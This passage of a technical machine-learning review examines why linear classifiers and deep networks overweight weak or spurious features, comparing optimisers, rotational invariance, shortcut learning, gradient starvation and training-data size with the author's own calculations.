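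The penalty is an unlikely cause. SMO ran with C = 1, which caps each training example's coefficient in the weights at 1. With 100 examples and 256 weak features of variance 10, an example needs a coefficient of only about 1/2,600 to reach its margin (own arithmetic). No coefficient reaches the cap, so the result is practically the standard maximum-margin classifier.

The intercept is a better candidate. A standard support vector machine leaves the intercept out of the penalty, so it can absorb any constant added to the features. Centring the features first would therefore not change the classifier's predictions. By the symmetry argument in the previous section, SMO should show no systematic skew on these data, however few examples there are (own derivation).

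Better convergence alone would probably not have this effect. By the approximation in the previous section, gradient descent run to its limit has a skew of 22 points on the same data, and that limit also penalises the intercept. Fitting the support vector machine to convergence twice, once with the intercept in the penalty and once without, would test whether penalising the intercept causes the skew. If it does, only the first fit will be skewed.

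The L-BFGS result is harder to interpret because Leino and colleagues don't report whether that fit had a penalty. With a penalty on the weights but not on the intercept, the same symmetry rules out a systematic skew at convergence. Without any penalty, separable data have no finite best fit, so the solver stops once the gradient of the loss is small enough, at a point that depends on its path from the starting weights. The weaker skew is consistent with an unpenalized fit, or with a run that stopped too early.

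A low skew does not show that SMO weights the features correctly. The maximum-margin direction for these data gives a weak feature roughly 0.65 times the weight of a strong one, while the optimal ratio is 0.1, and SMO approaches nearly the same direction. Leino and colleagues published no weights for either alternative solver, so their comparison is evidence about the skew but does not show whether those solvers overweight weak features less than gradient descent does.

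### Methods that cannot tell one axis from another

All three solvers are rotationally invariant, and methods of this kind have a known weakness when many features are uninformative. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) calls a method rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the new case in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Each feature after a rotation is a mixture of the old ones, so such a method has no built-in bias toward solutions that use a few of the original features over solutions that use a mixture of all of them.

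Ng's list of rotationally invariant methods includes the perceptron, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and logistic regression with either no penalty or an L2 penalty (on squared weights). It also includes neural networks trained by gradient descent, if their initial weights are random with no preferred direction. An L1 penalty, on the absolute values of the weights, breaks the invariance. Naive Bayes and decision trees that split on one feature at a time also lack it.

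Ng proved that for every rotationally invariant method, there is a problem in which one feature alone determines the label, but the method needs a number of examples at least proportional to the number of features. The proof starts from a standard result in learning theory that for any method and any number of features d, there is a linear rule and a distribution of inputs for which the method needs on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. That rule may use all the features, but rotating the inputs can make it depend only on the first, and a rotationally invariant method performs exactly as badly after the rotation.

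With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. Going from 100 features to 10,000 doubles that number, while a requirement proportional to the number of features grows 100-fold (own arithmetic). In Ng's simulation with 100 examples and one relevant feature, the error rate with an L1 penalty stayed low up to 1,000 features, while with an L2 penalty it approached 50%. The best possible error rate was about 5.5% (own arithmetic from the label model). The L1 penalty also did better when every feature carried some information but its importance halved from one feature to the next.

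Ng's lower bound concerns the worst case, and the hard distribution of inputs can differ from method to method. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) removes part of this limitation for regression in which the inputs have no preferred direction and the target is the first feature plus noise. A rotation-invariant method must do equally well on every rotated version of this problem, so it can't do better than the best possible method for a target direction chosen uniformly at random. This disadvantage remains even when examples outnumber features. With 1,024 features, a noise variance of 1 and 120 examples per feature, every invariant method has an expected error of at least 0.0083, while a non-invariant method has an error of at most 0.0012 with 99.9% probability (own arithmetic from the paper's formulas).

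*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to logistic regression. If each training example came with its true probability of class 1, gradient descent would find the exact weights once there were more examples than features. With ordinary yes-or-no labels, the excess loss of any rotation invariant method on new cases is at least of order (d − 1)/n, for d features and n examples. A method suited to sparse targets, where only s features matter, achieves s log d / n.

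These results apply to full-batch and stochastic gradient descent, as long as all weights share one step size and training starts from zero or from random weights with no preferred direction. Ghosh and colleagues show that gradient descent with very small steps is invariant at every moment of training, so stopping early does not help. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation breaks the invariance, because the scaling depends on the original axes.

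It is less clear how much of this applies to the 2018 data. The theorems concern irrelevant features, whereas the 256 weak features together carry most of the information. The two later papers also assume that all directions have the same variance, while Leino and colleagues made their weak features weak by giving them more variance. The general handicap of invariant methods still applies. A method built on the fact that the features are independent within each class has to estimate 258 variances, which is feasible with 100 examples. An invariant method cannot use that fact, and 100 examples are too few to estimate the 33,153 correlations between pairs of features (own arithmetic).

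### Adding to weights or multiplying them

Gradient descent adds something to each weight. The exponentiated gradient update, which Kivinen and Warmuth introduced in the 1990s, multiplies instead. Each feature has two positive numbers, v⁺ and v⁻, and its weight is v⁺ − v⁻. A step changes them as follows:

v⁺ becomes v⁺ × e^(−η × slope) and v⁻ becomes v⁻ × e^(η × slope)

It then rescales all of them so that they add up to 1. They start out equal, so every weight starts at zero.

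Suppose there are 1,000 centred features of variance 1, and the labels are −1 and +1. The first feature has a mean of 1 in the +1 class and −1 in the −1 class, and the other 999 are irrelevant. In 100 examples, the average product of label and feature is about 1 for the first feature. For each irrelevant feature, the average varies around 0 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

One step of gradient descent makes the weights proportional to these averages. The strong feature gets ten times the weight of a typical irrelevant one, but the 999 irrelevant features together add a chance error with a standard deviation of 3.2 to the score of a new case, while the strong feature shifts it by only 1. One multiplicative step with η = 5 gives the strong feature about 130 times the weight of a typical irrelevant one, because the exponential magnifies the difference between the averages.

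The table gives the resulting accuracy on new cases. The second row is for 256 weak features with variance 10 and a mean difference of 1, as in the 2018 data, after centring and rescaling to variance 1. The last column is for weights of equal size, which Adam's first step produces. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Data | Best possible | Gradient descent | Multiplicative, η = 5 | Multiplicative, η = 10 | Adam |
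|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 strong, 999 irrelevant | 84.1% | 61.9% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 51.3% |
| 256 weak | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 93.0% | 98.8% |

The multiplicative update does much better than gradient descent when one feature matters and worse when all of them matter a little. In the second case, it concentrates the weight on the features that happened to look best in the sample. Someone who expects the useful information to be spread across many weak features has no reason to switch from gradient descent.

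Gradient descent can produce the multiplicative behaviour. If each weight is a product of two parameters, w = u × v, the slope with respect to u is the ordinary slope times v, so small weights change slowly and large ones quickly. Warmuth and colleagues call a network built this way "spindly". With very small steps, gradient descent on it behaves like a multiplicative update on the original weights. The fault they describe therefore comes from combining gradient descent with ordinary weights, where each weight is a single parameter.

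Another experiment used small pictures of clothing and a network with two hidden layers. The network reached 85% accuracy with either ordinary or spindly input weights. When random pixels were added to double the number of inputs, the spindly network stayed at 85%, while the ordinary one fell to 71% and gave the random pixels almost as much weight as the real ones. Real pictures have preferred directions, so the handicap is not limited to the symmetric inputs that the theorems assume.

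### What Adam prefers

Adam adapts each weight's step by dividing the weight's average recent slope by the square root of its average squared slope. In full-batch training, these two quantities are almost equal in size at first, so every weight moves by about one step size in whichever direction reduces the loss, whether its feature is strong, weak or irrelevant. This is why Adam does so badly in the first row of the table and so well in the second, where equal weights are close to right.

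The division also makes Adam less sensitive to units than plain gradient descent. Switching a reading from grams to milligrams doesn't change the first step for its weight, so the reading's contribution to the score grows a thousandfold instead of a millionfold (own derivation).

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which equal weights lead a classifier to label every new case positive. The first feature equals the label, −1 or +1. The next two always equal 1, and each of the others occurs in only one training example. Adam and two related methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, give the first three features equal weights. The score of a new case is then proportional to its label plus 2, which is positive for both classes. Gradient descent makes no errors unless positive examples are very rare. With 60 positive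 and 40 negative training examples, it gives the first feature a weight of 0.97 and each constant feature about 0.01 (own arithmetic).

In this deliberately extreme example, the constant feature acts as an intercept, so the classifier again favours one class because its threshold is misplaced. *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems*, a 2018 reply to Wilson and colleagues, reports simulations in which a variant of AdaGrad classified new data better than gradient descent.

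Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that, in full-batch training on separable data, Adam approaches the maximum max-norm margin in the long run. This is the largest margin for a given size of the largest weight. Gradient descent instead maximises the margin for a given sum of squared weights. Suppose a weight of 1 on one feature gives the same margin on the training data as weights of 0.5 on each of ten features. The sum of squares is 1 for the single feature and 2.5 for the ten, so gradient descent favours the single feature. The largest weight is 1 for the single feature and 0.5 for the ten, so Adam favours spreading the weight (own example).

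The proof requires step sizes that shrink towards zero but add up to infinity. It also leaves out Adam's stability constant, a tiny number, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. With the constant included, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradients once the gradients are smaller than the constant, and Adam eventually approaches the same classifier as gradient descent.

*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long this takes. If the step size shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, the steps become gradient-like after a time that grows only as the squared logarithm of 1 divided by the constant. The classifier changes much later, after a time that grows as a power of 1 divided by the constant, because the weights are already large and each new step barely changes their direction. In experiments on eight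 datasets with 64 examples and 128 features, the smallest constant tried made the steps almost exactly gradient-like, yet 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained. A realistic training run may therefore end near the max-norm solution. Fan and Szepesvári find that the later change can improve or worsen accuracy, depending on the data.

Adam's result also depends on the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that with one example per step, Adam can depart from the max-norm solution and on some datasets reaches the same classifier as gradient descent. With single examples, the average squared slope includes the variation between examples, which is larger for noisy features. For centred blood readings with variances of 1 and 10, this would initially give the weak reading about 0.35 times the weight of the strong one. Full-batch Adam would give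 them equal weights, and the optimal ratio is 0.1 (own derivation).

Adam would probably not remove the skew in the 2018 data. If the intercept is trained like any other weight, the max-norm solution gains nothing from an intercept larger than the largest other weight. The synthetic row with 1,000 weak features needs an intercept about 500 times the size of a weak weight (own derivation). No one seems to have tested this. The comparison can also differ in networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that a two-layer network relied less on a spurious coloured patch when trained with Adam.

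### Dividing the blame

Gradient descent is responsible for the overweighting early in training, which a solver that corrects for curvature gets past sooner.

The overweighting that remains after long training arises when a rotationally invariant method has too few examples to learn which features are noisy, so it should also appear in support vector machines fitted by SMO. Any method loses some accuracy when examples are scarce, but on the 2018 data a method given the features' variances and their independence would lose only about one percentage point.

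The skew comes mostly from settings that a user can change, namely uncentred features and an intercept that starts at zero and learns at the same rate as every other weight. Blaming an inductive bias in gradient descent is therefore imprecise, because gradient descent produces the skew mainly under these settings, and other methods also overweight weak features. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may also overestimate these features. Publishing the weights and intercepts from all three solvers, trained on the same samples, would show how much each one does so.

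## When do deep networks overuse weak features, and when do they ignore them?

A linear classifier is given its features, but a deep network has to compute them from its input, and some are much easier to compute than others. Networks tend to rely on the easy ones. If an easy feature is weak, the network gives it too much weight. If an easy feature can fit the training data on its own, the network may hardly learn the other features, including weak ones that would have improved its predictions.

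### The last layer as a linear classifier

Leino and colleagues divide a network just before its last layer and treat the outputs of the earlier layers as given features. The last layer is then an ordinary linear classifier, so the definitions of weak features and feature asymmetry apply to it unchanged. Engineers use the same division when they retrain only the last layer of a trained network.

This view leaves out how the features are learned. Training adjusts the earlier layers and the last layer together, using the same labels. It therefore also sets the scale of each feature, which determines how fast the feature's weight grows. The earlier layers can also adapt to chance details of the training images, which makes the classes look easier to separate in those images than in new ones. Because the last layer can only weight features that the earlier layers compute, inspecting it can reveal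 a weak feature with too much weight, but not a useful feature that the network never learned to extract.

The last layer's threshold can also be misplaced, as in the linear case, because rectified activations are not centred. Leino and colleagues did not publish the means or intercepts for their networks.

### The two image networks of 2018

Both of their networks were VGG16 image classifiers, which have 16 layers of weights. One distinguished birds from frogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The other predicted whether a face in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, was labeled "attractive". The table gives the results before any remedy.

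| | Bird or frog | "Attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of class 1 (%) | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| Features pointing to class 1 (%) | 52.0 | 50.2 |
| Skew (points) | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Accuracy (%) | 93.0 | 79.6 |

The skew on CelebA is large enough to matter. If it is towards class 1, the network wrongly put 14% of all faces in that class and 6% in the other. Under the Gaussian model, a Bayes-optimal classifier with the same accuracy and class share would have a skew of about 0.1 percentage points (own arithmetic).

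Feature asymmetry does not explain the difference between the networks, because the bird and frog network has the larger asymmetry but the smaller skew. The last hidden layer of the CelebA network has 4,096 units, so 50.2% amounts to a surplus of only about 16 features (own arithmetic).

The bird and frog result is also probably larger than is typical, because Leino and colleagues chose the pair on which a VGG16 trained on all ten classes had shown the greatest disparity. They report 20 runs for the linear classifiers but don't say how many they did for the networks. With 1,000 test images per class, the choice of test images alone gives the 1.8-point skew a standard error of about 0.6 points (own arithmetic), and differences between training runs would add to that.

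Neither experiment tests whether scarce data causes the skew, because Leino and colleagues used the standard training sets and never varied their size. CelebA has about 162,000 training images, or 40 for each feature in the last hidden layer, whereas six of the seven real datasets for the linear classifiers had fewer than one example per feature. Leino and colleagues also trained both networks until convergence, so they had no obvious shortage of training steps. The results show that skew can occur in deep learning with balanced classes, but its cause could differ from that in the linear experiments.

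### Separating how good a feature is from how easy it is

To find out why a network prefers one feature to another, researchers have to vary how well a feature predicts the class and how easily the network can extract it, independently of each other. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets for this purpose in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Each example has two underlying quantities, called the core feature and the shortcut feature. Within each class, both are normally distributed with variance 1. Each feature's two class means are equally far from zero, on opposite sides.

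Predictivity is how often the sign of a feature matches the label. A class mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. Hermann and colleagues multiplied each feature by an amplification factor and placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Giving the shortcut a factor 64 times that of the core feature makes it dominate the input without changing its predictivity. In other experiments, they made a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, which a network has to undo.

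The core feature always had a predictivity of 90%, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With these values, a shortcut with 85% predictivity has an optimal weight 0.41 times that of the core feature, measured before amplification. At about 78%, the optimal weight is zero because the shortcut adds no information beyond the core feature. The next table gives the accuracy for a shortcut with 85% predictivity (own calculation).

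| Use of the two features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Core feature only | 90.0% |
| Optimal weights | 90.7% |
| Equal weights | 90.2% |
| Shortcut only | 85.0% |

Hermann and colleagues measured departures from the optimum by having each trained network classify 900 artificial cases, spaced evenly over a grid of shortcut and core values. A reliance score of 1 means the answers follow the sign of the shortcut alone, −1 means they follow the core feature alone, and 0 means equal reliance. They then subtracted the score of linear discriminant analysis, which computes the Bayes-optimal classifier for such data from the class means and correlations. They call the difference the shortcut bias.

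Their standard network had eight layers of 128 rectified units. They trained it with the squared loss on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over 10 runs. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, the networks relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The shortcut bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger with rectified or other nonlinear units than with linear units.

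One network shown in detail had a shortcut bias of 0.53. If its shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and its decision boundary was roughly straight, the optimal reliance score would be −0.67 and the network's score would be −0.14. It would then have given the shortcut about 2.6 times the proper relative weight. Its accuracy on cases like the training data would still be only half a percentage point below the optimum (own calculation). Ordinary test accuracy would therefore hardly reveal the overweighting, which does more harm when the shortcut stops agreeing with the label.

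The same bias appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and made the circle larger to make its feature more available. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object's colour, and at a size ratio of 4 it did so even when that colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the networks relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the networks rely more on the bird.

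They also trained networks on CelebA's "attractive" label, which had the 7.7-point skew in 2018, and varied how well smiling predicted it. As smiling became more predictive, accuracy on faces where smiling and the label disagreed fell by more than it would for an optimal classifier. A network can therefore overuse a feature on this task, but the experiment doesn't show that smiling caused the skew in the 2018 network.

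### Are linear networks free of the bias?

Hermann and colleagues conclude that linear networks are relatively free of shortcut bias and that a single hidden layer of nonlinear units introduces it. The apparent conflict with the overweighting in linear classifiers described in earlier sections comes from what their theory measures and how much data their experiments used.

Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so the network behaves like a linear classifier with a huge, fixed set of features. With the squared loss, the training error then splits into separate patterns over the inputs, called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue, a number that determines how fast the network learns it, just as variances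 determined learning speed for the linear classifier trained with the same loss.

To make the calculation possible, Hermann and colleagues assume that the cases in each class lie very close to their mean. A network with linear units then has only one eigenfunction that matters, and a network with rectified units has two (after a further approximation). They rescale one feature slightly and ask how much the shape of the network's prediction changes. In the linear network, the two features always have equal influence by this measure. In the rectified network, the more available feature has more influence if

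a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a₁ is the amplification of the more available feature, μ₁ is its class mean, and a₂ and μ₂ are the same quantities for the other feature. A shortcut with a predictivity of 85% would therefore need only 24% more amplification than a core feature with 90% (own arithmetic). The formula gives the direction of the preference but says little about its size. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure, so small changes of scale have almost no effect on it.

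The linear result holds because there is only one eigenfunction. Rescaling a feature changes the strength of that single pattern but not its shape, so the measure registers no effect. The theorem is still compatible with strong overweighting in linear networks, because each underlying feature contributes to the score in proportion to a²μ, the square of its amplification times its class mean. With an amplification ratio of 64 and predictivities of 85% and 90%, the shortcut contributes about 3,300 times as much as the core feature (own derivation). The proportions are the same after the first step of gradient descent.

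The experiments avoided most of that overweighting because they had plenty of data. The inputs had 100 dimensions, but all the variation came from two features, so the 3,200 examples gave 1,600 per feature. With that much data, a linear classifier has one best solution, which is close to the Bayes-optimal one, and gradient descent reaches it if training lasts long enough. The 2018 experiments had far fewer examples per feature.

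Some of the bias at the highest amplification ratios may come from unfinished training. At a ratio of 64, the shortcut has about 4,000 times the variance of the core feature, so a linear classifier needs thousands of steps to correct its initial reliance on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues trained for about 5,000 steps (own arithmetic). A nonlinear network can also overuse the shortcut permanently, because many different functions fit the training data and the network learns the easier ones first.

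### Why a common shortcut can keep its advantage

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (neural tangent kernel), Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found that without the assumption that cases lie close to their class means, linear networks also favour shortcuts. In their data, the shortcut agrees with the label in the large clusters and disagrees with it in the small ones.

They show that directions towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. These directions also keep more influence after training. If the cluster means are at right angles to each other, the final weight for the direction of cluster k under the squared loss has the size

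wₖ = πₖmₖ / (σ² + πₖmₖ²)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, mₖ is the distance of its mean from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. If σ² is zero, the shares cancel and a rare cluster gets the same weight as a common one. Otherwise the common cluster gets more. The table applies the formula to clusters with 45% and 5% of the data and means at a distance of 1 (own arithmetic).

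| Variance within clusters | Weight, common cluster | Weight, rare cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

The formula describes the best fit to unlimited data, so this result does not depend on scarce data or short training. In an example where each class has one common and one rare cluster, all with a variance of 0.1, the classifier gets 3.7% of all cases wrong with the weights in the table, compared with 5.7% if all four weights are equal. But its error rate on the rare clusters rises from 5.7% to 20% (own calculation). Relying more on the common pattern therefore reduces overall error on data like the training data, but does harm when the exceptions matter or become more common.

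Nagarajan and colleagues traced lasting reliance on a spurious feature to the slow growth of the weights under the logistic loss. Lim and colleagues found the same reliance under the squared loss, which has no such growth, so the tendency towards the maximum-margin classifier cannot be the only cause. When they added a penalty that kept the network's outputs small, the decision boundary moved towards that of the squared loss but still depended on the spurious feature.

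In photographs of birds on land and water, Lim and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 recognised 93% of waterbirds in front of water but only 47% of those in front of land, a clear sign that it relied on the background. The evidence that availability explains this reliance is weaker. Lim and colleagues measured the availability of a "shortcut label" that they had constructed from the network's own test predictions. With the logistic loss, that label's availability exceeded the true label's by 0.015 on the bird task, with an uncertainty of 0.045.

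Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in the images and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The network first labelled every image a landbird, the more common class, and later learned to use the background. Class imbalance alone can therefore cause near-constant predictions early in training.

### How one feature can starve the others

Under the logistic loss, a network can instead ignore useful features because it learns another feature faster. Once the faster feature has given an example a score of 5 on the correct side, the prediction error is almost zero, and the example contributes 75 times less gradient to every other feature than it did at the start (own arithmetic). If this happens for all examples, the remaining features receive almost no gradient.

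In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define this effect. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens between two overlapping features of unequal strength, in a very wide network trained with the logistic loss and a small penalty on squared weights. A starved feature gets less weight than it would without the other feature, but not necessarily zero.

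Pezeshki and colleagues' clearest illustration uses two crescents of points, one for each class, and a network with 500 hidden units. When the crescents interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could only just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several common ways of limiting overfitting restored the curve.

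In a larger experiment, a network learned to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The colour of the digit agreed with the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test images. The network classified 91.1% of the training images correctly, but only 23.7% of the test images. Without colour, a network classified 73.0% of the test images correctly.

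The network's low test accuracy does not in itself show that it neglected shape, because colour is the stronger feature in the training data. Colour gives the right label about 85% of the time if the two parts of the training data are equally large, while the shape of the digit gives it only 75% of the time. A Bayes-optimal classifier for the training data would follow colour whenever colour and shape disagree, and would therefore get only 10% of the test images right (own arithmetic), compared with the network's 23.7%.

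The network's confidence is better evidence of a fault. When Pezeshki and colleagues showed it images with a colour but no digit, the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.00. Since colour is right only 85% of the time, the entropy should have been 0.42 (own arithmetic, assuming natural logarithms). The network treated colour as certain, so evidence from the shape could seldom change its answer. Here the network neglected the weaker feature and also gave the stronger one more weight than its reliability justified.

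*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem of unequal quality by using data in which every feature can predict the label perfectly, but with decision rules of different complexity. The simplest feature needs one threshold to separate the classes, while the others need four because the classes alternate in five bands along the axis. If the bands are symmetrical about zero, both classes have the same mean, so the first training step of a linear classifier gives such a feature no weight.

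To test which features each trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomised some of them and measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of class 1 above a random member of class 0. The AUC fell to 0.5, or chance, when they randomised the simple feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all the complex features together. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and increasing the number of complex features made no difference.

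This preference for simple features is called simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition, under which a network has simplicity bias if its predictions depend only on a low-dimensional projection of its input. By either definition, the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored features that could have helped them classify correctly. This did not reduce their accuracy on data like the training data, because the simple feature was sufficient there.

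### Which feature comes first

Whether a network overuses a weak feature or ignores it depends partly on the order of learning. A 2026 analysis gives a formula for a simple model with separate parts for the core and the spurious feature. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the spurious part grows faster at the start if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

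where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With α = 95%, the spurious feature comes first if it is more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature (own arithmetic). In that case, the expected loss on the exceptions rises as soon as training begins, while the loss on the majority falls.

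The factor 2α − 1 is also the ratio of the two weights after the first step in the example of Nagarajan and colleagues. A spurious feature therefore needs some advantage in strength to be learned first, and high availability provides it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the spurious feature is learned first in a case where this advantage is very large. In an XOR problem, the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input is informative alone. A shortcut that correlates directly with the label reduces the loss immediately, so stochastic gradient descent learns it first.

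The order also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes experiments on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph. Networks with rectified units relied mostly on the digits. Replacing those units with specially trained activation functions shifted the preference towards either part. The paper concludes that stochastic gradient descent does not inevitably produce simplicity bias, although the networks still came to rely mainly on simple features after enough training.

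Earlier training can also reverse which feature a network favours. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats in data where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. A network that started from random weights relied on colour. One already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, relied more on the animal. The animal was equally predictive for both networks, but the pretrained one could already recognise it.

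### Whether the first feature is enough

Starvation happens only if the quickly learned feature fits nearly all the training examples. If it is right for only 90% of them, the errors on the other 10% stay large and keep changing the weights on the remaining features. This explains why the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored the complex features completely, while those of Hermann and colleagues, trained with a shortcut that was at most 90% predictive, could use both features in the wrong proportions.

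A large network can also memorise the exceptions, reaching a low training loss without learning the feature that would explain them. Memorising is easier when there are few exceptions, so a small training set could let a network overuse a weak feature and stop improving. This is an inference from the mechanism, but it fits *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026), which predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as data increase.

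### How small the initial weights are

In a network, the effective weight of a feature is a product of parameters from several layers, as in the simple case w = u × v from the previous section. If both start at the same small value, the squared loss gives

dw/dt = 2w(c − Vw)

where c and V are again the feature's covariance with the label and its variance. A feature with a small covariance can therefore stay near zero long after a stronger one has finished growing. If the parameters start large, and we subtract the network's initial output, the factor in front is nearly constant. The weights then grow in the same way as in an ordinary linear classifier (own derivation).

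The effect depends on why a feature is weak. The table compares two weak features, each with a final weight a tenth of the strong feature's. One is noisy, with the same covariance as the strong feature but ten times the variance. The other is faint, with the same variance but a tenth of the covariance. Each value is the ratio of the weak weight to the strong weight when the strong weight reaches half its final size (own calculation).

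| Weak feature | Correct ratio | Large initial parameters | Small initial parameters (w starts at 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Faint | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |

The noisy feature has about twice its proper relative weight whether the initial weights are large or small. The faint feature has the correct relative weight when the initial weights are large. When they are small, it is practically absent and takes 7.5 times as long as the strong feature to reach half its final weight. It eventually reaches its final weight under the squared loss, but under the logistic loss the strong feature may fit the training data first and remove the gradient that the faint feature needs, so a network with small initial weights may go on ignoring the faint feature.

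Tests on real networks are limited. The simulations for the XOR proof used small initial scales, 0.001 and 0.0001, so they do not show what a large one would do. One comparison between these scales also changed the network's width from 100 units to 10. A controlled test would use data with one noisy and one faint feature, and vary only the initial scale while keeping the data, width and step size fixed.

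### Which optimiser trains the network

Adam's equal-sized first steps should help the network pick up features it would otherwise learn slowly. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this in *The Rich and the Simple* with data in which one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes well, but the best boundary bends and also depends on vertical position.

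Under gradient descent, the upper and lower clusters pull each hidden unit in opposite vertical directions, and these pulls nearly cancel. The horizontal pulls add up, so all the units turn towards the horizontal axis and the boundary becomes straight. Adam responds mainly to the sign of each gradient, so even a small vertical gradient left over causes a full step. Some units therefore turn diagonally, and the boundary bends. Vasudeva and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of Adam without momentum, starting from small weights.

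For the cluster positions in one of the paper's simulations, the straight boundary misclassifies 0.6% of cases and the bent one about 0.07% (own calculation from the paper's formulas). Adam also did better on real data. On four benchmark datasets with spurious features, two of images and two of text, networks trained with Adam were more accurate on their worst group than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

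However, the proof does not cover starvation, because it uses a loss that gives every example the same weight in the gradient throughout training, even if the network already classifies it correctly. Under the logistic loss, an example's weight shrinks as the network learns to classify it correctly. When Pezeshki and colleagues switched to Adam on their separable crescents, the network still ignored the vertical position, and Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias with several optimisers. Adam may help mainly when the easy feature leaves enough errors for the other features to keep receiving a useful gradient. One could test this by training with both optimisers on the interlocking and the shifted crescents and measuring reliance on each position throughout.

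Step size may also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links large steps to less dependence on spurious features. Adam and gradient descent usually run with different step sizes, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret. In the three-cluster simulation, for example, Vasudeva and colleagues used 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for Adam.

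Adam does not fully remove the bias toward available features. Hermann and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 networks in their image experiments with Adam, and those networks still relied more on the larger object when it was the less predictive one.

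## Does more training data always reduce the reliance?

More training data does not always reduce a classifier's reliance on a weak or spurious feature. In the synthetic experiments of Leino and colleagues, the skew and the excess weights both shrank as the training set grew. In other settings, however, reliance first rises with the amount of data and falls only later. A larger sample can also increase reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut predicts the correct label for nearly all the new examples.

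### Images with a planted signal

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, planted a spurious feature in photographs and varied the number of training images. They used CIFAR-100's 50,000 small training images, which fall into 100 classes, and randomly labelled half of the classes positive and the rest negative. They then inverted the colours of images more often in one half than in the other. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so whether an image was inverted was alone enough to predict its label 80% of the time.

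They trained ResNet-110 networks on random subsets of 10% to 100% of the images. Even the smallest subset had 5,000 images, more than any of the seven real datasets in the 2018 study. Networks trained on fewer images made proportionally more passes over them, so every network received the same number of updates. This separates the effect of more examples from that of more training steps, which the 2018 curves may mix.

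Accuracy rose steadily with the number of images. As the training set shrank, the networks at first exaggerated the association between inversion and predicted class more, but they exaggerated it less when the set became very small. Hall and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a network trained on very few images overfits, learning chance patterns in its sample instead of the planted one. Overconfidence kept rising as the data shrank, so it was a poor guide to how much a network exaggerated the planted signal.

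Hall and colleagues also tracked the networks during training and found that amplification was strongest early on. The networks soon classified most images correctly when inversion agreed with the label, but improved slowly on the others. Hall and colleagues then trained networks to detect inversion, with the pictured object as the misleading signal. Early in training, these networks weakened the association instead of amplifying it. This supports the view that networks learn the more available feature first, whether or not it is the better one.

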